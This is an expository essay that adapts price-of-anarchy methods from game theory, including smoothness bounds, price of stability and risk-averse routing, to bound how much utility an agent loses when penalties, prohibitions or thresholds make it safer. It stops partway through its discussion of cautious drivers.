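# Bounding the Utility an Agent Loses When It Is Made Safer: Methods from the Price of Anarchy

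## How game theorists bound the cost of selfish behaviour

An agent is anything that chooses actions to score well on an objective, such as a driver who wants a short trip or a program that plays chess. Designers who want an agent to do less harm might forbid certain actions or subtract a penalty from its score. The changed agent will often do worse on the original objective. The question is how much worse it can do in the worst case, and whether anyone can put a number on that in advance. Game theorists have worked on a similar problem since the late 1990s. They ask how much a group can lose when its members act selfishly and without coordination, and they usually answer with a ratio called the price of anarchy. Whether their methods can also bound the loss from making an agent safer depends on how those methods work.

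### Games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that determines each player's cost from the strategies they all choose. For example, drivers on a road network choose routes, and each driver's cost is their travel time, which depends on the routes the other drivers take. An outcome is a full list of choices, one per player. It is an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) when no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own choice. The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all the players' costs. No player is trying to minimise that sum, so an equilibrium can have a far higher social cost than the outcome a central planner would pick.

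The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any outcome. A value of 1 means that selfish behaviour adds no cost, and a value of 2 that it can double the total. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999 for scheduling jobs on parallel machines, as Halpern (2008) recounts in *Computer Science and Game Theory*. Papadimitriou coined the name, according to Roughgarden (2002) in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*.

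When players receive payoffs instead of incurring costs, computer scientists invert the ratio and divide the best possible total payoff by the total at the worst equilibrium, as *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) notes. Under this convention, 1 still means no loss and larger numbers are worse. The ratio makes sense only when both totals are positive, and its value changes with the choice of zero for utility. This is part of a wider dependence on representation that Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) aim to remove in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*.

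### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads connect two towns. The first is long but wide, and takes one hour however many cars are on it. The second is short but narrow, and takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. There are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on the delay.

Every driver takes the narrow road. Even with everybody on it, the trip lasts an hour, which is no longer than the wide road takes, and if anybody stays away it is shorter. At equilibrium, then, x = 1 and the average trip lasts 1 hour. Now suppose that a planner can send a fraction x of the drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one. The average trip becomes

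x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Half of the drivers still need an hour, exactly as before, and the other half now need only thirty minutes. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst ratio in any network with delays of the form ax + b, where x is the traffic and a and b are not negative. With such delays, the worst ratio for a large, complicated network is no higher than for two parallel roads.

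The time lost to selfish driving depends heavily on the shape of the delay function, though. If the narrow road's delay is x^p instead of x, for some large p, the road stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams abruptly. The equilibrium is the same as before, since with everybody on the narrow road the trip takes 1^p = 1 hour. The planner now minimises x · x^p + (1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives (p + 1) · x^p = 1, so at the optimum the narrow road takes only 1/(p + 1) hours and carries a fraction (p + 1)^(−1/p) of the drivers. With p = 100, the planner moves about 4.5% of the drivers to the wide road. The remaining 95.5% then arrive in 1/101 of an hour, about 36 seconds, and the average over all drivers falls from the full hour at equilibrium to roughly 0.055 hours.

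In general the optimal average is 1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p), and the price of anarchy is 1 divided by that number:

| Power p in the delay x^p | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 18.3 |

The ratio grows about as fast as p divided by its natural logarithm, so the price of anarchy is unbounded when delays can be arbitrarily steep.

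Roughgarden and Tardos found a different kind of guarantee that holds even when delays rise steeply with traffic. If delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, the total delay at equilibrium is at most what a perfect planner would incur in moving twice as much traffic between the same places. Doubling the traffic is a generous allowance, but the result shows that some useful statements about the loss are still possible when the ratio is unbounded.

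### Good and bad equilibria

All equilibria in Pigou's example have the same cost. Many games have several equilibria with very different costs, so it matters which one the players reach. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-player game in the table below. Each player picks A or B, and each cell lists the first player's cost, then the second's. The number w can be anything above 1.

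| | Second player picks A | Second player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks A | w + 1, w + 1 | w, w |
| First player picks B | 1, 1 | w + 1, w + 1 |

If the first player picks B and the second picks A, each has a cost of 1. Either player's cost would rise to w + 1 if they switched alone, so this outcome is an equilibrium. It also has the lowest total cost. If the first picks A and the second picks B, each has a cost of w, and switching alone would again lead to a cost of w + 1. This outcome is therefore also an equilibrium, and the players can reach the better one only by switching together. With w = 100, the total cost is 200 in the bad equilibrium and 2 in the good one.

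The price of anarchy here is w. The price of stability, which is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, is 1. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues explain when to use the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. Sometimes a designer can propose an outcome to all the players at once, and each player then decides whether to stick with it. The designer will propose the best outcome that no player wants to leave, which is the best equilibrium, so the price of stability is the right ratio. When nobody can propose an outcome, the price of anarchy is the safer measure.

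In one network game, k players need links and split the price of each link equally among its users. Suppose two links connect the same two points, one costing 1 and the other k. If everybody uses the expensive link, each player pays k/k = 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving. The group pays k when it could have paid 1, so the price of anarchy is k.

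Even the best equilibrium in such games can cost more than the cheapest plan. Suppose k players can share a common link that costs slightly more than 1, and player i can instead use a private link that costs 1/i. The cheapest plan puts everyone on the common link, where each pays slightly more than 1/k. But player k's private link costs exactly 1/k, so player k switches to it. The others now split the common link k − 1 ways, which makes it slightly too expensive for player k − 1, and so on until nobody uses it. In the only equilibrium, every player uses a private link, and the total cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

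Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability in their game is never worse than this. They assign every outcome a number, called the potential. When a player makes a selfish improvement, the potential falls by exactly the amount that player saves. The potential is at least the total cost and at most the total cost times the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where k is the number of players. If players start from the planner's optimum and improve their own positions one at a time, the potential falls at every step, so the process must stop at an equilibrium. The cost there is at most that sum times the optimal cost. For 100 players the sum is about 5.2, while the price of anarchy can reach 100.

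### The smoothness inequality

In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) observed that many of the known proofs of bounds on the price of anarchy follow one template. The template does not require finding the worst equilibrium, which may be very difficult in a complicated game. He first presented it in 2009, under the name smoothness.

Let s and o be two outcomes of a game. It helps to think of s as what the players are actually doing and of o as what a planner would have them do. Write Cᵢ(s) for the cost to player i in outcome s, and C(s) for the sum over all players. Write Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for what player i would pay after switching alone to the planner's choice oᵢ while everybody else carries on as in s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes s and o,

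Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would have if that player alone switched. The right side bounds this total by a sum of the planner's cost and the current cost, weighted by λ and μ. When λ and μ are small, the other players can raise the cost of a good choice only by a limited amount.

Suppose now that s is an equilibrium, that λ is positive and that μ is less than 1. Then

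C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), by the definition of social cost,

≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because at an equilibrium no player gains by switching alone,

≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s), by smoothness.

Moving μ · C(s) to the left side gives (1 − μ) · C(s) ≤ λ · C(o). Every equilibrium therefore costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

Congestion games show the template at work. The players in such a game use shared resources, such as roads or machines, and the cost of a resource to each of its users depends on how many users it has. In an affine congestion game that cost is ax + b for x users, with a and b not negative. Each player now counts as a whole unit, unlike Pigou's drivers. The proof rests on a small fact about whole numbers, which Christodoulou and Koutsoupias discovered: for all whole numbers y and z from zero upwards,

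y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Suppose z players use a resource in s and y players use it in o. If just one of those y players switches to it, the resource will have at most z + 1 users, so that player has a cost of at most a(z + 1) + b there. The costs of all y switches, considered separately, add up to at most y · (a(z + 1) + b). By the inequality, this is no more than 5/3 times the resource's total cost to its users in o, plus 1/3 times its total cost to them in s. Summing over all resources shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

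The bound of 5/2 cannot be improved, because a game with only three players reaches it. The game has six resources, g₁, g₂, g₃ and h₁, h₂, h₃, and the cost to each user of a resource equals its number of users. Player i can take either the pair gᵢ and hᵢ, or the next player's g together with both of the other players' h's. If everyone takes the pair, no resource is shared and each player's cost is 2, for a total of 6. If everyone takes the larger set, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. A player who switched alone to the pair would be the third user of one resource and the second user of the other, at a cost of 3 + 2 = 5. Since switching doesn't lower the player's cost, this outcome is an equilibrium, and its total is 15/6 = 5/2 times that of the first outcome. At the loads in this game (y = 1 with z = 2, and y = 1 with z = 1),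 the two sides of the whole-number inequality are equal, so every step of the proof is tight.

The players in the bad equilibrium are only just willing to stay there. Piliouras and colleagues proved that if players in this game gradually shift towards choices that are better for them, their play moves away from the 5/2 equilibrium. They found the same kind of instability in the other standard worst cases for affine congestion games. The bound still holds, but players who learn this way will usually do better than the bound.

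### Players who randomise or learn by trial

The smoothness proof covers much more than exact equilibria. This matters because some games have no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice, and even where one exists, players may never find it. The proof uses the equilibrium condition once per player, to say that player i would not do better by switching to oᵢ, a fixed choice that doesn't depend on what the others do. The smoothness inequality holds for every outcome s, whether or not s is an equilibrium. So if s is random, the three lines still hold after averaging both sides of each.

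This includes several looser kinds of equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises independently and cannot lower their average cost by switching. Suppose four players each choose one of six identical machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. If they all choose different machines, each has a cost of 1. If each instead picks a machine at random, each shares it with half a rival on average, so the average cost is 3/2. No player can do better by favouring one machine, so this is also an equilibrium, and its ratio of 3/2 is well within the 5/2 bound. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately recommends a choice to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that nobody would gain by committing to one fixed choice before hearing the recommendation. The second line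 of the proof requires only this condition, the weakest of the three.

It also covers players who repeat a game and adjust as they go. A player's regret after many rounds is their average cost minus the average cost of the best single choice they could have stuck to throughout. Simple learning algorithms drive regret towards zero in any game, even if the players know nothing about one another's costs. Roughgarden averaged the three lines over the rounds and found that the average social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus the players' total regret divided by 1 − μ. This bound holds even if play never settles down. In an affine congestion game it is 5/2 times the optimum plus 3/2 times the total regret, and the regret term fades as the players learn.

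Selfish players do only slightly more damage when they don't quite minimise their own costs. In affine congestion games, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 if each player accepts a cost up to 10% above the best they could get by switching alone.

The guarantee depends on regret going to zero, however. Learners who react too strongly to yesterday's traffic can overshoot. Piliouras and colleagues studied large populations in symmetric networks with delays of degree p, and found that standard learning rules with large steps can lead to behaviour whose average cost is 2^p times the optimum. This ratio can arise with just two identical roads. If all the traffic swings together from one road to the other, each driver faces a delay of 1, which is 2^p times the delay of (1/2)^p under an even split.

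Smoothness proofs fail for some games and give too large a bound for others. In some models of network formation, players incur an infinite cost if the network falls apart, and one player switching alone to the planner's choice can break it. No finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition for those games, although researchers have bounded their price of anarchy by other means. When each player picks one of several parallel links with affine costs, the worst ratio for equilibria in which no player randomises is 4/3. No smoothness proof can show this, because smoothness bounds also cover mixed equilibria, and some of those are worse. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) proves that the bound is also loose when the players' costs do not add up to the social cost, for instance because a road authority charges tolls that it does not count as a loss.

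### One bound for a whole class of games

Researchers usually study a class of games, such as all affine congestion games, and define the price of anarchy of the class as the worst value over all its members. If they knew every detail of a single game, they could often compute the loss directly. The bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games holds for any number of players, any set of resources and any nonnegative a and b. A designer can therefore use it even when the details of the game will only become known after the system is running.

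That generality requires the conditions on the class to hold exactly. The two-player table above is a congestion game with straight-line costs on four shared resources, but some of its cost lines have a negative b, so its price of anarchy is w, which can be far above 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues point out that this can happen with ordinary costs. If a machine takes 1 second for a single job and an extra 2 seconds for each further job, because it has to cool down in between, its cost is 2x − 1. Every cost that can actually occur is positive, but the line is negative at x = 0, so the 5/2 guarantee no longer applies.

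When the conditions do hold, the worst-case ratio depends on very little else. Roughgarden proved that for selfish routing with many small drivers, the worst case over all networks occurs on a few parallel roads, under mild assumptions about the delay functions. If the delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients, the highest power p alone determines the worst-case ratio, so the table of ratios for Pigou's example gives the bound for every network. For this reason, Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, calls Pigou's example and its simple variants universal bad examples.

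Data networks provide a case with two parameters. The delay on a link of capacity u that carries traffic x is often close to 1/(u − x), which shoots up as the link fills. Without further conditions the price of anarchy is unbounded. But if every link has capacity at least u and the total traffic is at most R, with R below u, the worst ratio is exactly

(1 + √(u/(u − R)))/2.

When the total traffic R is half the smallest link capacity u, selfish routing causes at most 21% more total delay than the best possible routing. At 99% of that capacity, it can cause up to 5.5 times as much, and this bound grows without limit as R approaches u. An engineer who knows u and R can calculate the bound without knowing the network's layout or where the traffic is going.

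## Applying the method to a single modified agent

When a game has a single player that minimises its own cost, and nobody else's cost counts, every equilibrium is an optimum and the price of anarchy is 1. The smoothness inequality gives the same result. If the player switches to the planner's choice, the outcome is the planner's outcome, so the inequality holds with λ = 1 and μ = 0, and the bound λ/(1 − μ) is 1.

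A single agent falls short of the optimum only if it chooses by some standard other than its original objective. Designers can cause this with a safety modification, which is any change meant to reduce harm by altering the agent's objective, allowed actions or way of choosing. The modified agent's choice then replaces the equilibrium, the original agent's choice replaces the planner's optimum, and the original objective measures the utility of both.

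### Cost ratio and additive loss

Suppose a delivery company uses a program to plan its drivers' day, and the program picks whichever plan delivers the most parcels. Write u(x) for the number of parcels that plan x delivers, and x* for the plan with the highest u. The company then changes the program to reduce accidents, and the modified program picks a plan y. There are two obvious ways to measure what this costs:

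cost ratio = u(x*)/u(y),

additive loss = u(x*) − u(y).

If the old plan delivers 100 parcels and the new one 80, the cost ratio is 1.25 and the additive loss is 20 parcels. When the objective is to minimize a quantity, such as hours of driving, the ratio is the new plan's value divided by the old plan's. Neither measure counts the accidents avoided, so the company must weigh the loss against the benefits of the modification.

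The company could calculate both numbers for a single day by running the two programs, but a bound would hold for every road map and set of orders that meets some condition.

Game theorists already score agents by an objective other than the one they pursue. In utility design, a designer gives each of several agents an artificial utility function and judges the resulting equilibrium by the whole system's objective. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses a linear program to find the artificial utilities with the best worst-case ratio when agents have limited information about one another.

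Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, applied a cost ratio to a single agent that gives too much weight to immediate costs, as people do when they procrastinate. In one of their examples, an agent has to reach a goal in three steps, and at each junction it counts the next step at full cost and all later steps at half. The lowest-cost route has steps of 16, 2 and 2. Its true cost is 20, but the agent counts it as 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. The agent counts a route with three steps of 8 as 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, so it starts on that one. At the next junction, it counts the rest of this route as 8 + 4 = 12 and a detour with steps of 2 and 16 as 2 + 8 = 10, so it takes the detour. Its total cost is 8 + 2 + 16 = 26, which gives a cost ratio of 26/20 = 1.3. Kleinberg and Oren call this ratio a "price of irrationality".

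In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) also studied caution, using the ratio of what an agent earns at an equilibrium to what it can guarantee itself whatever the other players do. "Safety" here means protection for the agent, not for anybody else. Suppose two players each send a message over one of two lines. The faster line is worth 1 to a lone user and the slower one 0.8, and sharing a line halves its value. At the mixed equilibrium, each player picks the faster line with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average. A player who instead picks it with probability 4/9 earns 2/3 on average no matter what the other player does, so caution doesn't reduce its average earnings from the equilibrium level. In larger games of this type, caution can reduce earnings, but not by much. Tennenholtz found a cautious strategy with a ratio of 9/8 when there are many players, and one with a ratio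 of 4/3 when the two lines can have any speeds.

Nobody seems to have published a general theorem that bounds the loss from safety modifications specifically, but simple bounds are easy to prove. The three below are derived here, not taken from the literature.

### Three elementary bounds

Suppose the modification changes how much the agent values each option, but only by a limited factor. The original utility u is never negative, and the modified utility v satisfies

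a · u(x) ≤ v(x) ≤ b · u(x)

for every option x, where a and b are positive. The modified agent picks the option y with the highest v. Then

a · u(x*) ≤ v(x*) ≤ v(y) ≤ b · u(y),

so the cost ratio u(x*)/u(y) is at most b/a.

For example, the delivery company might tell its program to discount the parcels in a risky plan by up to half. Then a = 1/2 and b = 1, and the ratio can't exceed 2, though it can come close. If the riskiest plan delivers 100 parcels but is scored as 50, the program will choose a safe plan that delivers 51 instead, and the ratio is 100/51, or about 1.96.

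The method gives no bound for a hard prohibition, because a banned plan counts as 0 however many parcels it delivers, so a = 0. The loss can itself be arbitrarily large. For example, if the banned plan delivers 1,000 parcels and the only permitted plan delivers one, the ratio is 1,000. Bounding the loss requires some knowledge of the permitted plans. If the company knows that some permitted plan always delivers at least a third as much as the best plan, the ratio is at most 3. Limits on expected harm raise a similar difficulty, although they rule out less.

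The company could instead subtract a penalty for harm. Let C(x) be the harm from plan x, say the expected number of near-misses, and let w be the number of parcels the company is willing to give up to avoid one of them. The program now maximises u(x) − w · C(x). Since it picks y over x*,

u(y) − w · C(y) ≥ u(x*) − w · C(x*),

and therefore

u(x*) − u(y) ≤ w · (C(x*) − C(y)).

The additive loss is at most w times the harm avoided. With w = 5, a plan that delivers 100 parcels with 8 near-misses scores 60, and a plan that delivers 70 parcels with 1 near-miss scores 65. The program picks the second plan and delivers 30 fewer parcels, which is within the bound of 5 × 7 = 35.

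This bound holds even if utilities are negative, and the company can set w without knowing what plans will be available. But it does not limit the ratio. A plan with 100 parcels and 20 near-misses scores 0, so the program would choose a plan that delivers one parcel with no near-misses. The loss of 99 parcels is within the bound of 100, but the ratio is 100. The bound also uses C as the program measures it. If the program counts harmless events as near-misses, the company will lose at most 5 parcels for each one avoided, but it may be no safer.

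Other agents accept any option that scores at least a threshold t, rather than maximising. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Let M be the highest available utility, and suppose that 0 < t ≤ M. The agent's choice scores at least t, so the cost ratio is at most M/t. The ratio equals M/t if the agent takes an option that scores exactly t, and 1 if it takes the best option. With a threshold of 80 parcels and a best plan of 100, the ratio is between 1 and 1.25.

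The range from 1 to M/t corresponds to the range from the price of stability to the price of anarchy, with acceptable options in place of equilibria. As with equilibria, which end is relevant depends on whether someone can suggest the outcome. If the company can suggest a plan and the program will accept any plan that passes the threshold, the best case of 1 applies. Otherwise the company should plan for the worst case of M/t.

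A fixed threshold does not bound the ratio if the best option can be arbitrarily good. On a day when 8,000 deliveries are possible, a program with a threshold of 80 may have a ratio of 100. Setting t at 80% of M keeps the ratio at or below 1.25, but requires someone to estimate M first.

### The step these bounds share with smoothness proofs

The bounds for a distorted objective and for a penalty both use the inequality v(y) ≥ v(x*), which means that the modified agent, judging by its own objective v, rates its choice y at least as highly as the original optimum x*. Smoothness proofs take the same step when they use the fact that no player at an equilibrium would gain by switching alone to the planner's choice.

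Each proof then requires a second inequality, relating the chooser's standard to the one used to judge the outcome. For the modified agent, this is a · u ≤ v ≤ b · u or the definition of the penalty. For a game, it is the smoothness condition with its constants λ and μ. The condition for games is harder to establish because each player controls only part of the outcome, so the proof must cover the case where one player follows the plan and all the others ignore it.

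Price of stability proofs are even closer to the single-agent case. In the network game of Anshelevich and colleagues, the potential is between 1 and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the total cost, and the outcome with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. At that outcome, the group behaves like one agent with a distorted objective, with a = 1 and b = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The ratio b/a equals their bound on the price of stability.

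Their proof makes only one comparison, between the potential of the chosen outcome and that of the optimum, as *An Hₙ/₂ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability of Undirected Network Design Games* (2014) points out. That paper also compares the chosen outcome with n other outcomes, where n is the number of players. In networks whose links can carry traffic both ways, this lowers the bound for 100 players from about 5.2 to about 4.5. A bound from a single comparison may therefore be larger than necessary.

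The argument starts from a potential, so it cannot be used for games without one. In *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018) studied congestion games in which some players add more traffic than others. Such games need not have a potential. When delays are polynomials of degree d, the price of stability is at most d + 1 if all players add the same amount of traffic, but can grow exponentially with d if they do not.

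The single-agent proofs require only the comparison with x*, so the agent need not be a perfect maximiser. If its search stops at an option whose modified score is up to ε below that of x*, the penalty bound grows by ε. The threshold agent never compares its choice with the optimum, and its bound comes from t alone.

### A general theorem for changes of reward

The published result closest to a general theorem concerns reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent takes. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and its score is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) asked how much an agent's score under one reward function can fall if it optimises another.

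Skalse and colleagues first needed a sensible distance between reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes them greatly without affecting the ranking of policies, and turning tiny rewards into tiny penalties reverses the ranking even though the numbers barely change. They therefore convert each reward function to a standard form, which removes differences that never affect the ranking, and divide the result by a measure of its size before measuring the distance d.

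Suppose the modified reward function scores policy y at least as highly as policy x. Skalse and colleagues proved that, by the original reward function,

score of x − score of y ≤ U · (best possible score − worst possible score) · d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two reward functions. If x is the original optimum, this bounds the additive loss as a share of the whole range of scores. The condition on x and y is the one in the elementary proofs: the agent rates its own choice at least as highly as the alternative.

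They also proved that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies meets the condition and has a loss of at least another constant times the range times d. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, one version of their distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure called EPIC.

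The theorem applies to changes in the reward function, but not directly to a shorter list of allowed actions or a new rule for choosing among them, such as a threshold. A designer could express a ban as a very large penalty, but the penalty would dominate the modified reward function and put it far from the original. The bound might then exceed the full range of scores and rule nothing out. The proofs also assume finitely many situations and actions.

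### Many decisions in a row

If a modification changes an agent's reward at each step by at most δ, it changes the total over H steps by at most Hδ. The modified total may be too low by Hδ for the best policy and too high by Hδ for another, so the agent can lose up to 2Hδ by choosing the other policy. If the delivery program makes 200 decisions a day, and the modification shifts the value of each by at most 0.05 parcels, the company loses at most 20 parcels a day. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a bound of this form for agents with a proxy reward, which only approximates the reward that matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise derives a limit on the loss from a limit on the difference between two scores.

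All this assumes that the agent ranks complete plans by one fixed standard, which an agent that replans along the way may not do. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) discuss a task whose cost rises each day. Say the cost is 1 on Thursday, 1.9 on Friday and 3.61 on Saturday, and the agent doubles any cost it would incur today. On Thursday, it compares a cost of 2 for acting now with 1.9 for acting on Friday, so it waits. On Friday, it compares 3.8 for acting now with 3.61 for acting on Saturday, so it waits again and incurs the cost of 3.61.

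Doubling some costs distorts them by at most a factor of 2, so the bound b/a would be 2, yet the cost ratio is 3.61. The proof fails because the agent, when deciding on Thursday, did not rate Saturday above Thursday. It put the cost of acting at 3.61 on Saturday and 2 on Thursday, and it waited because it expected to act on Friday. With more days of the same kind, the ratio grows exponentially.

An agent that correctly predicts its own procrastination will do the task on Thursday. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such an agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost, where b is the factor by which it inflates immediate costs. The comparison reverses when agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs. An agent that fails to predict its later choices collects at least 1/b of the best total, but one that predicts them may collect only an exponentially small fraction.

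*Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) shows that stopping the agent from making choices that conflict with its earlier plans is also enough to get a constant bound on costs. This matters for safety modifications that give an immediate risk more weight than the same risk tomorrow, since they could lead an agent to repeatedly put off a necessary but risky step.

### The choice of zero

The main objection to measuring the loss as a ratio of utilities is that the ratio depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but can greatly change the ratio. For example, if the original agent's choice has a utility of 10 and the modified agent's choice has a utility of 5, the ratio is 2. Adding 990 to both utilities gives 1000 and 995, and the ratio falls to about 1.005.

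| Change to every utility | Original choice | Modified choice | Cost ratio | Additive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Add 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,005 | 1.005 | 5 |
| Subtract 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 51 | 5 |
| Subtract 5 | 5 | 0 | No finite value | 5 |

Both agents choose as before in every row. Whoever picks the zero can therefore make the agent appear to lose almost none of its utility or nearly all of it from the same modification. The bound b/a has the same problem, because the condition a · u ≤ v ≤ b · u may hold for one choice of zero and fail for another.

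The price of anarchy has the same weakness. *D3C* (2020) notes that its strict definition assumes positive losses, but positive losses are not enough to keep the ratio bounded. The two-player game with costs 1, w and w + 1 showed this for straight-line costs with a negative coefficient. In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy of congestion games with such costs is unbounded even if the lines are nearly flat and every cost that can occur is positive.

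Suppose two players each pick one of two machines. For a small positive number ε, each player's cost is ε² if they pick different machines and ε if they pick the same one. The best outcome is for them to pick different machines. In another equilibrium, both pick at random, and each has an average cost of (ε + ε²)/2. The ratio of this cost to the best one is 50.5 when ε = 0.01, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Adding 1 to every cost leaves the players' incentives and equilibria unchanged, but it lowers the ratio at ε = 0.01 to about 1.005.

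Piliouras and colleagues also averaged over equilibria, weighting each by the share of starting points from which learning players reach it. In the game with costs 1, w and w + 1, the average cost is at most twice the optimum, even though one equilibrium costs w times the optimum. Shifting that game's costs can again make the average ratio arbitrarily large.

One reply is that some objectives have a zero that isn't arbitrary, such as zero parcels or a trip of zero minutes. For an agent in general, the natural candidate is doing nothing, with utility measured as the gain over an idle agent. An infinite ratio then means that the modified agent achieves no more than an idle one, so it has lost all of the original agent's gain. But doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. A program that stops steering a truck on a motorway might score −1,000. Measured from that baseline, utilities of 10 and 5 become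 1,010 and 1,005, and losing half of the original score looks like a loss of 0.5%.

Another reply is to normalise utilities before comparing them. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, subtract a reference value from each utility function and divide by a measure of its size, so that any two functions representing the same preferences become identical. Some versions of this don't suit a ratio. In their experiments the reference value is the average over all outcomes, so some normalised utilities are negative unless all outcomes are equally good. It is simpler to set the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 and report the loss as a share of that range, as Skalse and colleagues do for policies. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change this share, but adding or removing options can. If the options score 10, 5 and 0, going from 10 to 5 loses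 half the range. Adding an option that scores −990, which neither agent would ever take, reduces that loss to 0.5%.

Additive bounds avoid the question of zero, because a constant added to both utilities cancels out of their difference. They can also be combined with ratios. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, study a method in which several language models submit answers to a question and another model selects one. They call such a method (ρ, γ)-approximate if

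ρ · (expected utility of the selected answer) + γ ≥ expected utility of the best available answer.

Setting γ = 0 gives a pure ratio bound, and setting ρ = 1 gives a pure additive one. In one of their theorems, utilities run from −1 to 1, a scale on which a ratio alone can be meaningless. Adding k to every utility changes a guarantee of (ρ, γ) to (ρ, γ − (ρ − 1)k), so the additive part depends on where zero is set unless ρ = 1.

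An additive bound depends on the unit of utility. Multiplying all utilities by 100 turns a loss of 5 into a loss of 500. This is harmless when the unit is a parcel, an hour or a dollar. But when utility is just a number that a training program produces, a loss of 5 means little without a known difference to compare it with, such as the gap in utility between the original agent and one that acts at random.

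## Drivers who avoid uncertain routes

Travel time has a natural zero, so ratios of travel times are meaningful, and game theorists have used them to measure how much longer trips take when drivers avoid uncertain roads. They compare the same drivers with and without a cautious objective. No other published work comes closer to a ratio that measures how much utility an agent loses through a safety modification. The main difference from modifying a single agent is that many drivers become cautious at once, and each driver's route affects traffic for the others.

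### The model

*The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2014) considers a road network like Pigou's, with a great many drivers all travelling from the same start to the same destination. Each road has a mean delay, which never falls as traffic rises. The actual delay varies randomly around this mean because of factors such as weather and accidents. These variations are independent across roads, so the variance of a route's delay is the sum of the variances of its roads' delays.

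A cautious driver picks the route with the lowest value of

mean delay + γ · variance of the delay,

where γ measures how much the driver dislikes uncertainty. An ordinary driver has γ = 0 and looks only at the mean.

When travel time is measured in hours, its variance is in squared hours, so γ is measured per hour. *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing* (Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2018) gives the example of a route with a mean of 1 hour and a variance of 0.25 squared hours, or a standard deviation of half an hour. If γ is 2 per hour, the driver counts this route as 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 hours. The same calculation in minutes gives 90 minutes.

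The social cost includes only mean delays. Nikolova and Stier-Moses argue that a planner cares about the long run, in which the random parts average out, and about emissions, which depend on the total time cars spend on the road. Mean delay is therefore the original objective, and the variance term is the modification.

They also assume that the variance on each road is at most κ times its mean delay, at the traffic levels the cautious drivers produce. A cautious driver therefore treats the delay on any road as at most 1 + γκ times its mean. Suppose from here on that γ is 2 per hour and κ is 0.25 hours, so that the unitless product γκ is 0.5.

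### One driver, then many

A single driver on roads with fixed delays is easy to analyse. For every route,

mean delay ≤ mean delay + γ · variance ≤ (1 + γκ) · mean delay.

This is the condition for a distorted objective with a = 1 and b = 1 + γκ, so the driver's cost ratio is at most 1 + γκ. With γκ = 0.5, a driver might take a reliable 1.49-hour road to avoid an uncertain one that averages 1 hour, but would not take a reliable 1.51-hour road.

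When all drivers are cautious, their route choices change the delays. Nikolova and Stier-Moses define the price of risk aversion as the worst-case ratio of the social cost at an equilibrium of cautious drivers to that at an equilibrium of ordinary drivers on the same network.

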